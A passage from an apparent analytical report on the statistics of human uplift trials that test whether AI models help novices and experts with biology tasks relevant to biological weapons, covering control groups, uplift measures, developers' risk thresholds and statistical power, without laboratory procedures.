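The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell culture task, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls. The p-value of 0.059 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a test for differences in either direction would have given roughly 0.1. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The gap was wider among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement (80% against 62.5%, p = 0.025), but this comparison deserves less weight because people were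 excluded after random assignment.

The AI group also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Half of its members had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for half of the controls. The paper's headline figure is a difference of about six days in average time (P = 0.02). That average in effect treats anyone who had not succeeded by the end as having taken the whole period, so some of the six days reflects more people succeeding with AI rather than people succeeding faster. People with AI typically needed three attempts and controls four.

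### Progress through the steps

Because so few people finished the later tasks, the researchers also recorded how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at all but one, the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its own summary, with the same exception.) In a statistical model, the probability that AI users tended to get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

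This is more informative than the main outcome alone, but less impressive than 21 wins out of 22 sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An early lead can therefore carry through to the end.

A lead can also carry over from one task to another. Participants had to complete cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. Of those who completed it, 14 of 53 in the AI group (26%) and 9 of 42 controls (21%) produced the virus. About half of the AI group's relative advantage in virus production therefore came from having more people qualify to try. Giving everyone healthy cells at that point, in line with the Los Alamos recommendation, would have produced a cleaner test of the later task.

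The researchers had also chosen one intermediate milestone per task in advance. The AI group did better on three of the four milestones, and the groups tied at 13% on the one for virus production. That tie means little, because some people passed the final test without reaching the milestone. Ten people in the AI group reached it, but 14 passed the final test, for which the researchers had lowered the pass mark.

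### How participants searched

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and used them more than any single website. They made fewer web searches than the controls but still often watched videos. They rated YouTube above any single model, as the controls did. But they could divide their votes among several models, so this doesn't show that they preferred YouTube to AI as a whole.

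Among controls, each standard deviation of extra YouTube searching was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the AI group, the odds ratio was close to 1. The difference is consistent with a chatbot partly replacing the videos, but it could easily be due to chance. More persistent people may also have searched more and succeeded for other reasons.

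About 60% of the AI group uploaded images for a model to analyse, which could have helped with problems that are hard to describe in words. The researchers could not count images sent to Claude, so the true share may be higher. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Why AI did not help more

Many specialists had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial's paper reported average forecasts that 12% of controls and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

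One explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In the chat logs, they could provide usable steps for cell culture but often got sequences and materials wrong in DNA assembly. People with AI requested their first materials for DNA assembly sooner than the controls did, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that even this rate overstated the AI group's performance. It covers a part of DNA assembly that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

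But many of the 56 had requested incorrect pieces along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than 21%.

The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done with the right approach, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable in general. Even so, the recount makes it much harder to blame the results on poor hands-on skill alone. It doesn't show that bad advice put the AI group at a disadvantage, since the controls may have made just as many wrong choices. Fourteen controls completed the task, so at least that many must have chosen correctly without AI. Checking the controls' notebooks in the same way would show whether AI users chose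 better or worse than they did.

Another explanation is that the novices asked poor questions. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful, but this doesn't settle the question, because the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several important mistakes that the newer models don't.

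Poor prompting is partly a problem of weak models, because a vague question matters less if the model asks for the missing detail or works out what the user needs. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think future trials could find more uplift. That seems likely for DNA assembly, although a better answer helps only if the novice follows it and can do the work.

Tacit knowledge may not have been the main barrier. If it had been, AI should have helped least with the most hands-on work, but it appeared to help least with DNA assembly, which began with a problem that participants could solve on a screen. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet over half of the controls managed it and the AI group did better still. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Anthropic's experience with its eight participants.

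The tasks may also have been too hard for the time available. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 58.5% of controls would complete DNA assembly and 42% would produce the virus. The actual figures were 18% and 12%. In the AI group, 17 of the 77 people never even requested materials for DNA assembly. (The paper also says that controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with its planning assumption of 53%.)

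The difficulty of the tasks explains why so few people finished and why the trial was underpowered, but not why the AI group trailed on DNA assembly while leading on every other task. Bad advice from the AI could explain that result, but so could chance, since the groups differed by only two successes.

A future trial could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving a random half of each group the correct solution to the computer-based part. If that half succeeded much more often than the other half, wrong choices in the computer-based part would be the main obstacle, whereas similar success rates would mean that the difficulty lay in the laboratory work.

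### Other laboratory evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported better results for AI users in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It said that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. But the report gave no results for an internet-only group, and AISI does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026. For comparison, over half of the controls in Active Site's trial succeeded at cell culture without AI.

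The model's help may explain the link between heavier use and success, but people who got further also had more to ask about, and determined people may have both asked more and worked harder. Active Site found no clear link between use and success.

In AISI's comparison of written work, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus that people using the internet alone had (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In Active Site's trial, the odds of success with AI were about 1.8 times the controls' for cell culture and 0.8 times for DNA assembly. The tasks and models differed, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much uplift disappears in the laboratory, but it does show that predicting practical success from a gain in written protocols is risky.

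Even Active Site's participants had advantages that a real novice might lack. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, they worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project, and their DNA assembly task was simpler than much real DNA assembly. AI might have helped with the difficulties the trial left out, or those difficulties might have stopped people whatever AI they had. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. It recommends running them every six months if possible, and says a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger barrier than cost.

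## How the control group's score turns into an uplift figure

After graders score both groups, researchers combine the results into an uplift figure. They can subtract the control group's score from the AI group's, divide one by the other, or compare how many people in each group reached a certain level. The same results can look dramatic or modest depending on the method, especially when the control group did very badly or very well.

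### Four ways to compare two groups

Let C be the share of the internet-only group that succeeds at a task, and A the share of the AI group. Three common measures of uplift are:

**difference = A − C**

**ratio = A ÷ C**

**odds ratio = [A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [C ÷ (1 − C)]**

The headline result of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the report on the benchmark trial, is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls. That figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. At 5%, there are 0.053 right answers for each wrong one, and at 17% there are 0.205, so the odds rose by a factor of nearly 4. (Rounding explains the gap between this and 4.16.)

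Odds ratios and ordinary ratios are close when success is rare, so the paper's wording makes little difference here. At higher success rates, they can differ widely. A rise from 50% to 80% also has an odds ratio of 4, but people with AI succeed only 1.6 times as often.

The 95% confidence interval for the 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If the controls' accuracy was 5%, that interval puts the AI group's accuracy between 12% and 27%.

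The table compares this result with the one for cell culture in the laboratory trial, where 55% of controls and 69% of the AI group succeeded:

| Measure | Benchmark trial, overall | Laboratory trial, cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 points | 14 points |
| Ratio | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | About 4 | 1.8 |
| Reduction in failures | 13% | 30% |

The same results could be reported as AI more than tripling success in the benchmark trial and raising it by a quarter in the laboratory, or as AI preventing 13% of failures in the benchmark trial and 30% in the laboratory. The choice of measure changes which effect looks larger, but the tasks are too different for either comparison to show where AI helped more.

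The fourth measure, the share of people who reach a threshold score, depends on where researchers set the threshold. Suppose five controls score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and five people with AI score 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The average rises from 5 to 6. With a threshold of 7, the share who reach it doubles from 20% to 40%. With a threshold of 8, nobody in either group reaches it, so the uplift on this measure is zero.

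Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by publishing both groups' scores, since readers can use them to calculate whichever measure they want but can't recover them from a ratio alone.

### Results by test in the benchmark trial

The benchmark trial's paper prints both groups' scores for the following tasks:

| Task | Internet only | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 5.4 |
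| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.309 | 4.0 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.611 | 4.7 |
| Coding task that nobody solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

The AI group also did better on a coding task involving a laboratory robot and on the trial's other four test sets. The paper shows the controls' scores on those four only in a chart. Long-Form Virology was the task for which everyone received the key paper.

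The paper's introduction calls the pathogen test "the most extreme case", with scores about four times as high as the control group's. But the virology test has a larger ratio, and the gene fragment task has both a larger ratio and a larger difference.

### When controls score near zero or near the maximum

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails a task, and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone succeeds. Either can hide a real difference between the groups, as may have happened on the coding task that nobody solved.

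When only the controls score near zero, the ratio of the two groups' scores is large and unstable because its denominator is so small. On the virology test, two people attempted each of 60 questions. If half of those attempts were without AI, the controls' score of 0.051 represents about three correct answers. One more correct answer would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 4, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8. The difference between the two scores would have changed by less than 0.02 in either case.

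Some of those three answers may also have been lucky guesses. Participants had to judge every statement in a list of 4 to 10 correctly, and random guessing gets a list of four right about 6% of the time. A couple of lucky guesses can't explain a gain as large as the one on this test, but "more than five times as accurate" describes it much less reliably than "23 points more accurate".

Easy tasks have the opposite problem. If 90% of controls succeed, AI can add at most 10 percentage points, and the ratio can't exceed 1.11 even if everyone using AI succeeds. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot had this problem.

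The Los Alamos researchers recommended tasks that few or no controls can complete. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement but make the ratio of the two groups' scores nearly meaningless, so a trial that uses them should report the difference between the scores.

Ratios of scores also depend on how many easy points a marking scheme contains. Suppose the controls average 10 out of 100 and the AI group averages 30, a ratio of 3. If the scheme had included 20 more points that everyone earns, the averages would be 30 and 50 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 1.7 with no change in anyone's ability.

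### Anthropic's trials

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic as having reported a human uplift trial on biological weapons, although OpenAI and Meta had published trials of older models. Anthropic's cards are therefore the best record of how one company has used such trials over time.

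| Model and date | Participants | Internet only | AI group | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | 25% | 63% | 2.53× |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | 25% | 42% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 controls, 10 with AI | About 34% | 67% | 1.97× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 20 PhDs in two groups | Chart only | Chart only | About 2× |
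| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6 controls, 12 with AI | Chart only | Chart only | Significant, no ratio given |

The first two rows come from the trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of at least 5× would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. The controls averaged 25%, so even if everyone with AI had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4×, below the 5× threshold.

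Anthropic also had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term where it reported the result. If raw uplift means the difference between the groups, this criterion was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the AI group's own score, people with Opus 4 fell 17 percentage points short.

The lower threshold, 2.8×, was easier to cross by chance. With the AI group at 63%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Two groups of 8 to 10 people can easily differ by more than those 2.5 points. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% ± 13% but doesn't explain what the range represents.

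Anthropic's own rule allowed it to treat Opus 4's 2.53× uplift as acceptable. But it judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution. That was sensible, given the uncertainty in the control score. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, whose test participants had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

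### The virology trials

To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the marking scheme, which listed 18 critical failures that would each probably make a protocol unworkable. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift of more than 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI group.

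The AI group scored 0.668, so the reported uplift of 1.97× implies a control score of about 0.339. If one of the 11 controls had scored five or six percentage points lower, the uplift would have reached 2×.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tightened the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, explaining that this better represented the obstacles people face when they try to carry out a complex protocol. It also stopped listing a ratio among the warning signs. The AI group averaged 6.6 failures. The Opus 4.6 card lists the earlier Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the change.

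Anthropic reports that in the next trial, people with access to Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. That result would have crossed the old threshold but was well short of the new one. Their protocols were significantly better than the control group's, but none was complete.

The technical case for the new line is good, although moving the line two months before a model would have crossed the old one looks bad. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 would leave fewer than 1% of protocols with no failures, while an average of 1.8 would leave about 15%. The old line was therefore far from the point at which many people could write a working protocol. It could still have served as an early warning, and Anthropic could have kept both.

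The new rule also doesn't use the internet-only group's score. If people with AI averaged 1.5 failures and controls averaged 1.6, the rule would flag a model that had barely helped. It would not flag a model that cut the average from 12 failures to 2.

Anthropic avoided this in a separate trial for Opus 4.6 by requiring both a significant difference from the controls and at least some complete successes. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological work. People with AI scored about twice as high as the controls, but graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

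### Uplift figures without an internet-only group

Some of Anthropic's 2026 trials had no control group. In one, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders had to judge from each plan how much the model had contributed. Graders can assess a plan's quality, but they can only guess how good it would have been without AI.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic continued in this direction and no longer listed the virology protocol trial among its evaluations. Five three-person teams planned biological scenarios with the model and reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but Anthropic describes no internet-only teams. RAND's study had already shown that such opinions can match results poorly. A smaller chemistry trial did compare seven people with AI to three controls.

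Anthropic's strongest evidence about Mythos 5's help with novel threats came from an exercise on protecting crops. Teams of two, each with a biologist and an AI expert, produced strategies in 16 hours that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team did the work without AI, so the graders' estimate takes the place of a control group. Two of the three teams with general biologists also beat all three teams with specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but without a control group, nobody knows how large that advantage was on this task.

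*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. But it objected that the finding relied too heavily on the subjective judgments of a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten.

OpenAI had also moved some of its testing to automated questions by 2025. Amazon and Reflection still published human trials in 2026, but Reflection's had no internet-only group.

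### Reusing an old control group

A company that tests several models a year could save money and expose fewer people to dangerous material by comparing each model with the same internet-only group. Medical researchers call such a group a historical control, and it works only if nothing else that affects the scores has changed.

The virology trials show how much can change. Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days, and those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four. Anthropic attributes the later controls' higher scores to the extra time, and calculated each model's uplift with that trial's own controls:

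| | Internet only (implied) | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, two days | 0.274 | 0.498 | 0.224 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5, four days | 0.339 | 0.668 | 0.329 | 1.97 |

If Anthropic had compared Opus 4.5 with the older controls, it would have found an uplift of about 2.4×, well above its warning line of 2×. Part of that uplift would have come from the Opus 4.5 group having two more days to work, so Anthropic was clearly right to use the newer controls.

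The table also shows that the size of the increase between the two trials again depends on the measure. The ratio rose by only 8%, while the difference rose by almost half.

Anthropic compares models with the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative. But that alternative also changes, so an old control group shows only what the internet offered at the time.

Reusing a control group also repeats its sampling error in every comparison. If the true control average is 30% but one small group happens to score 25%, a model whose users score 60% will appear to give an uplift of 2.4× instead of 2×, and every later model compared with that group will also look more helpful than it is. New control groups would also differ from the true average by chance, but not always in the same direction.

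It is unclear whether the six controls in the Mythos Preview card took part in the same trial as the new model's users or in an earlier one. The card's figure of 6.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 is the same as in February, so Anthropic appears to have reused at least that group's results.

A cheaper compromise would be to recruit a few new controls each time and combine them with the old ones if the two groups score similarly. Graders should then mark old and new answers together, without knowing which are which, so that a change in grading standards isn't mistaken for a change in the controls' performance.

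### Rules for deciding whether uplift matters

Companies have used quite different rules to decide whether an uplift is large enough to worry about:

| Rule | Does it use the controls' results? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: more people score at least 8 out of 10 | Yes | Ignores any gain that doesn't cross the line |
| Anthropic, May 2025: 5× is high risk, 2.8× or less is acceptable | Yes | A strong control group can make 5× impossible |
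| Anthropic, November 2025: more than 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | Only for the ratio | A small change in the controls' score can decide the outcome |
| Anthropic, February 2026: fewer than 1.8 critical failures | No | Doesn't measure what the model added |
| Amazon, 2026: a significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, in both new and revised plans | Yes | Treats a rise from 5% to 15% like one from 85% to 95% |

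The rules can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points exceeds Amazon's minimum, but its ratio of 1.70 is well within what Anthropic considered acceptable. Amazon would also have required statistical significance and a second comparison. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a 1-to-10 scale, or 9.8% of its range, so they would have narrowly missed Amazon's cut-off even if the gain had been significant.

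Amazon's 10% threshold prevents a tiny but statistically significant gain from counting as material, but it is less clear why the threshold should be 10% rather than 5% or 20%. Gupta and colleagues tried to base one of their additional criteria on real events by comparing experts' estimates of each plan's chance of success with the success rate of known historical attempts. The biology plans fell below the historical rate, with an average estimated chance of 7% for delivering a weapon and 2.6% for causing mass casualties. This method connects the scores to events outside the trial, but it relies on experts' guesses about plans that nobody will carry out, and it measures how good the plans are rather than how much the AI improved them.

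### Why no rule identifies a dangerous amount of uplift

An uplift figure says how much better people did on a task, and the danger depends on several things the trial doesn't measure. As a simple illustration:

**extra successful attacks = number of attempts × (chance of success with AI − chance without it)**

Suppose that an attack requires both a good plan and successful laboratory work, and that AI raises the chance of a good plan from 25% to 50%. If the laboratory work succeeds 2% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1%, which means an expected 0.2 extra successful attacks in 40 attempts. If the laboratory work succeeds 0.02% of the time, the expected increase is only 0.002. The uplift measured in the planning trial would be 25 percentage points, or 2×, in both cases.

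This example also illustrates the best argument for ratios. As long as AI doesn't affect the other steps, doubling the chance of passing one step doubles the chance of passing the whole sequence, whereas a 25-point gain in planning adds half a point or less to that overall chance. But this argument applies to probabilities of success, and most planning trials report average marks. A plan with twice the marks may still contain a fatal mistake, so doubling the marks may not double the plan's chance of working, or change it at all. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, every participant, including those who scored well, made at least one critical error.

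AI could also change the number of attempts by making an attack seem feasible to people who would otherwise not have tried. Uplift trials can't detect this because the researchers choose the task and pay people to attempt it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world, and says its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. The trial results don't include the details of the threat analysis behind its 5× and 2.8× lines, so outsiders can't check the analysis's assumptions about attackers and laboratory work. Even people who accept the same estimate could reasonably set different limits, because they would still have to decide how much additional risk to accept in return for a model's benefits.

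## Statistical power and the meaning of a null result

A trial has a null result when it finds no significant difference between its groups. This can happen because AI had no effect or because the trial was too small to detect the effect. RAND's study, OpenAI's 2024 study and the 2025 laboratory trial all reported null results on their main measures, and their published figures show roughly how large an uplift each could have missed.

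### What RAND's p-value measures

Anyone with RAND's 12 main scores can check its p-value of 0.64 by counting. In each of the four scenarios, one of three teams had only the internet, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible ways to assign the internet-only teams. If AI made no difference, each team would have scored the same in either group, so the gap between the groups can be recalculated for all 81 assignments. In 53 of them (65%), the gap is at least as large as the 0.22 points that Mouton and colleagues observed. This is nearly the same as the p-value they calculated with a t-test, a standard formula.

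A gap that chance alone would produce about two times in three is no evidence of an effect. But the p-value calculation starts by assuming that AI has no effect, so it can't show how likely that assumption is. Even if AI had improved the plans by half a point, a few strong teams in the internet-only group could have produced the same p-value.

### The range of effects that fits RAND's data

A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows which effects remain plausible. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimated difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with other teams:

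**standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)**

Here n is the number of teams in each group and s is the standard deviation of their scores. RAND's four internet-only teams had a standard deviation of 0.583 and its eight AI teams had one of 0.995, so the standard error is 0.46. For a trial this small, the 95% interval extends about 2.25 standard errors either side of the estimate (in a large trial, it would be about 2):

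**−0.22 ± 2.25 × 0.46 = about −1.25 to +0.80**

If researchers ran many such trials, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. RAND's result is therefore compatible with AI making plans more than a point worse on the nine-point scale, or 0.8 points better.

Two other reasonable methods, one that assumes the groups have the same spread and one that compares teams within each scenario, give an interval of about −1.4 to +1.0. Four internet-only scores are too few to estimate the spread well, so the interval's exact limits matter less than its width.

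Mouton and colleagues printed p-values but no intervals, which makes some results look more informative than they are. The interval for LLM A runs from −1.8 to +2.0, so LLM A could have added two points to the average plan. This is the widest interval of the three viability comparisons, even though LLM A's p-value of 0.87 seems to be the strongest evidence of no effect.

### What RAND could have detected

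Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result. The smallest detectable effect is the true effect that gives a study this much power.

Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant (2.25 × 0.46 = 1.03), but the trial would not reliably have detected a true effect of that size. If AI improved plans by 1.03 points, about half of such trials would measure a smaller difference and miss significance, so the power would be only about 50%. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the power to reach 80%. For an improvement of half a point, the power was about 17%, so about five out of six such trials would have missed it.

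Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. A gain in RAND's trial had to be at least 1.03 points to be significant, so if the true gain were half a point, any significant estimate would have been at least double the true one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A large uplift in a small trial therefore needs as much caution as a null result.

RAND's other estimate, that a sample ten times as large would detect a difference of 0.22, is too optimistic. With 120 teams and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 0.14, and an observed difference would need to be about 0.29 to be significant. A true difference of 0.22 would reach significance in only about a third of such trials. Raising that to half would take about 200 teams, and reaching 80% would take about 400 teams, or 1,200 people.

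The difference of 0.22 is a poor basis for choosing a sample size, because it is only what the trial happened to find, and it was a decrease. It makes more sense to plan around the smallest improvement that would cause concern. If that were half a point, about 80 teams would be enough to detect it.

### Fifty comparisons at OpenAI

OpenAI's study had 25 people in each group. At that size, a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI, has 80% power to detect a difference between the group averages of about 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. If the standard deviation were 2 points, that would be a gain of 1.4 points.

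This calculation assumes a single test. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure, for each task and for each cohort. It doesn't give the total, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 comparisons. If AI had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold would be:

**1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%**

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value must be below 0.001 to count as significant, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. The correction also makes real effects much harder to detect. The smallest detectable effect rises from about 0.7 to between 1.1 and 1.2, and the power to detect an effect of 0.7 falls from about 80% to 23%. Restoring 80% power would take about 65 people per group.

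The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are related. The same people did all five tasks, and someone who gives an accurate answer will often give a complete one too, so the 50 tests gave fewer independent chances of a false positive than 50 separate experiments would have.

Marcus, who wanted a single test of accuracy, argues that the correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and publicise whichever one worked. He also complains that OpenAI didn't say which test it used, but OpenAI's appendix lists two, a one-sided t-test and a rank-based version.

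His remedy, a single test registered in advance, is the right one for the next trial, but it can't fully fix this one because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have chosen total accuracy before seeing the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that researchers name one primary outcome before the trial begins, treat the others as secondary, and fix the weights in advance if they want to combine several measures into one score.

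Choosing total accuracy as the main outcome in advance would have made OpenAI's trial much more sensitive without adding participants. With one test in each cohort, the trial would have needed to correct for two comparisons rather than 50, and it could have detected an effect of about 0.8. Combining the cohorts into one test, with 50 people in each group, would have lowered the detectable effect to about 0.5. The task-by-task results would still have been useful for describing where GPT-4 seemed to help.

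OpenAI's footnote that total accuracy would have been significant without the correction also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the footnote refers to the experts and the same one-sided test, the standard deviation of their average scores must have been below about 1.9 points. If it was 1.5, the 95% interval around their gain of 0.88 would run from roughly 0 to 1.7 points. "At most a mild uplift" would fairly describe the lower half of that interval, but 1.7 points is nearly a fifth of the scale's full range.

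### How the 2024 results became "no effect"

Many people learned about both studies from headlines, including RAND's own. RAND titled its press release "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". DailyAI gave this as the title of the report and told readers "We're OK for now". It also said the report confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a chatbot might save some time but the laboratory work would still be hard. RAND's study tested only planning, so it could not confirm anything about laboratory work.

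A forum post a week later was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. Its text was more careful, warning that the study was too small to detect small effects but concluding that models did not have a strong effect. That is still too confident if a gain of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale counts as strong. A later edit added Marcus's objection and said that methods like the t-test would have given a significant result. But OpenAI had used t-tests, and the disagreement was about the correction.

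*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* contradicted itself. Its subtitle described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search", but its opening paragraph called the model "barely more helpful than the web". The opening paragraph is close to what OpenAI found. The subtitle presents a positive but uncertain estimate as zero, and a score for written answers as a level of risk.

Anders's headline, that GPT-4 made the task "slightly easier", matched the direction of the result. Anders also repeated Gizmodo's suspicion that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' concerns. OpenAI funded its own study, which is a good reason to read it carefully, but it also published the footnote that critics used against the company.

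Walsh warned early on that neither study was conclusive and that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. If the differences had held in larger trials, OpenAI's would have shown that GPT-4 helped, while RAND's would have shown that AI made plans worse.

The coverage thus turned "no significant difference" into "no effect", and "no effect on plans" into "no risk". When Brent and McKelvey argued nearly two years later that newer models did increase the risk, readers who remembered the headlines could easily have thought that RAND was reversing an established finding, although the 2024 study had never established that the effect was zero.

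### Why 153 people were not enough

The laboratory trial had far more participants and a proper power calculation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the researchers expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

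Both assumptions were ambitious. The researchers expected AI to nearly triple the odds of success, and they expected almost one in five novices to succeed without it. Even if the outside forecasters had been right in predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, the power would have fallen to about 75%.

Only nine people in the trial completed the sequence, five of them controls. When an outcome is this rare, the number of successes limits the evidence more than the number of participants does. With five successes among the controls, the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the controls' rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

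The researchers recalculated the trial's power using the controls' actual success rate of 6.6%. The power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (12% of the AI group succeeding) and about 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (17% succeeding). Detecting an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power would have required roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

This is a legitimate use of a power calculation after a trial, since the researchers combined the observed baseline with effect sizes they chose. They would have learned nothing new by putting the observed effect into the formula, because a trial that finds almost no difference will always seem to have had little power to detect it.

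What the main result rules out depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the controls', with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a ratio of 2.15 and falls within that interval. In percentage points, the interval runs from about −10 to +7, which clearly excludes the corresponding gain of 21.6 points. The trial therefore shows that AI did not enable an extra fifth of these novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but it does not rule out that AI doubled a very small success rate.

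The cell culture result is also less definite than its p-value of 0.059 may suggest. The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +29. The difference was not statistically significant, but most of the interval represents a benefit from AI, and some of it a large one.

### Combining the five tasks

To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a model to all five tasks together after seeing how few people had completed them. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.)

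A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Researchers start with a prior, a rough statement of which effects are plausible before seeing the data, and update it with the results. If the model and prior are right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The Bayesian model also gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps on such a task, which a p-value cannot provide.

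The method is called partial pooling. Suppose AI seems to raise success by about 30% on four tasks and lower it by 20% on a fifth, which hardly anyone completed. Analysing each task separately would leave the fifth estimate at a 20% drop, with a very wide interval. Merging all the tasks would ignore differences between them. Partial pooling moves the fifth estimate toward the other four, and moves it further when the task has fewer successes.

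For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, in the controls' favour, but the model's estimate was 1.32, in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate was higher because the model also used the other results, especially the AI group's lead in cell culture, and attributed that group's lower completion rate on the core sequence mostly to chance.

That is reasonable if the following assumptions hold:

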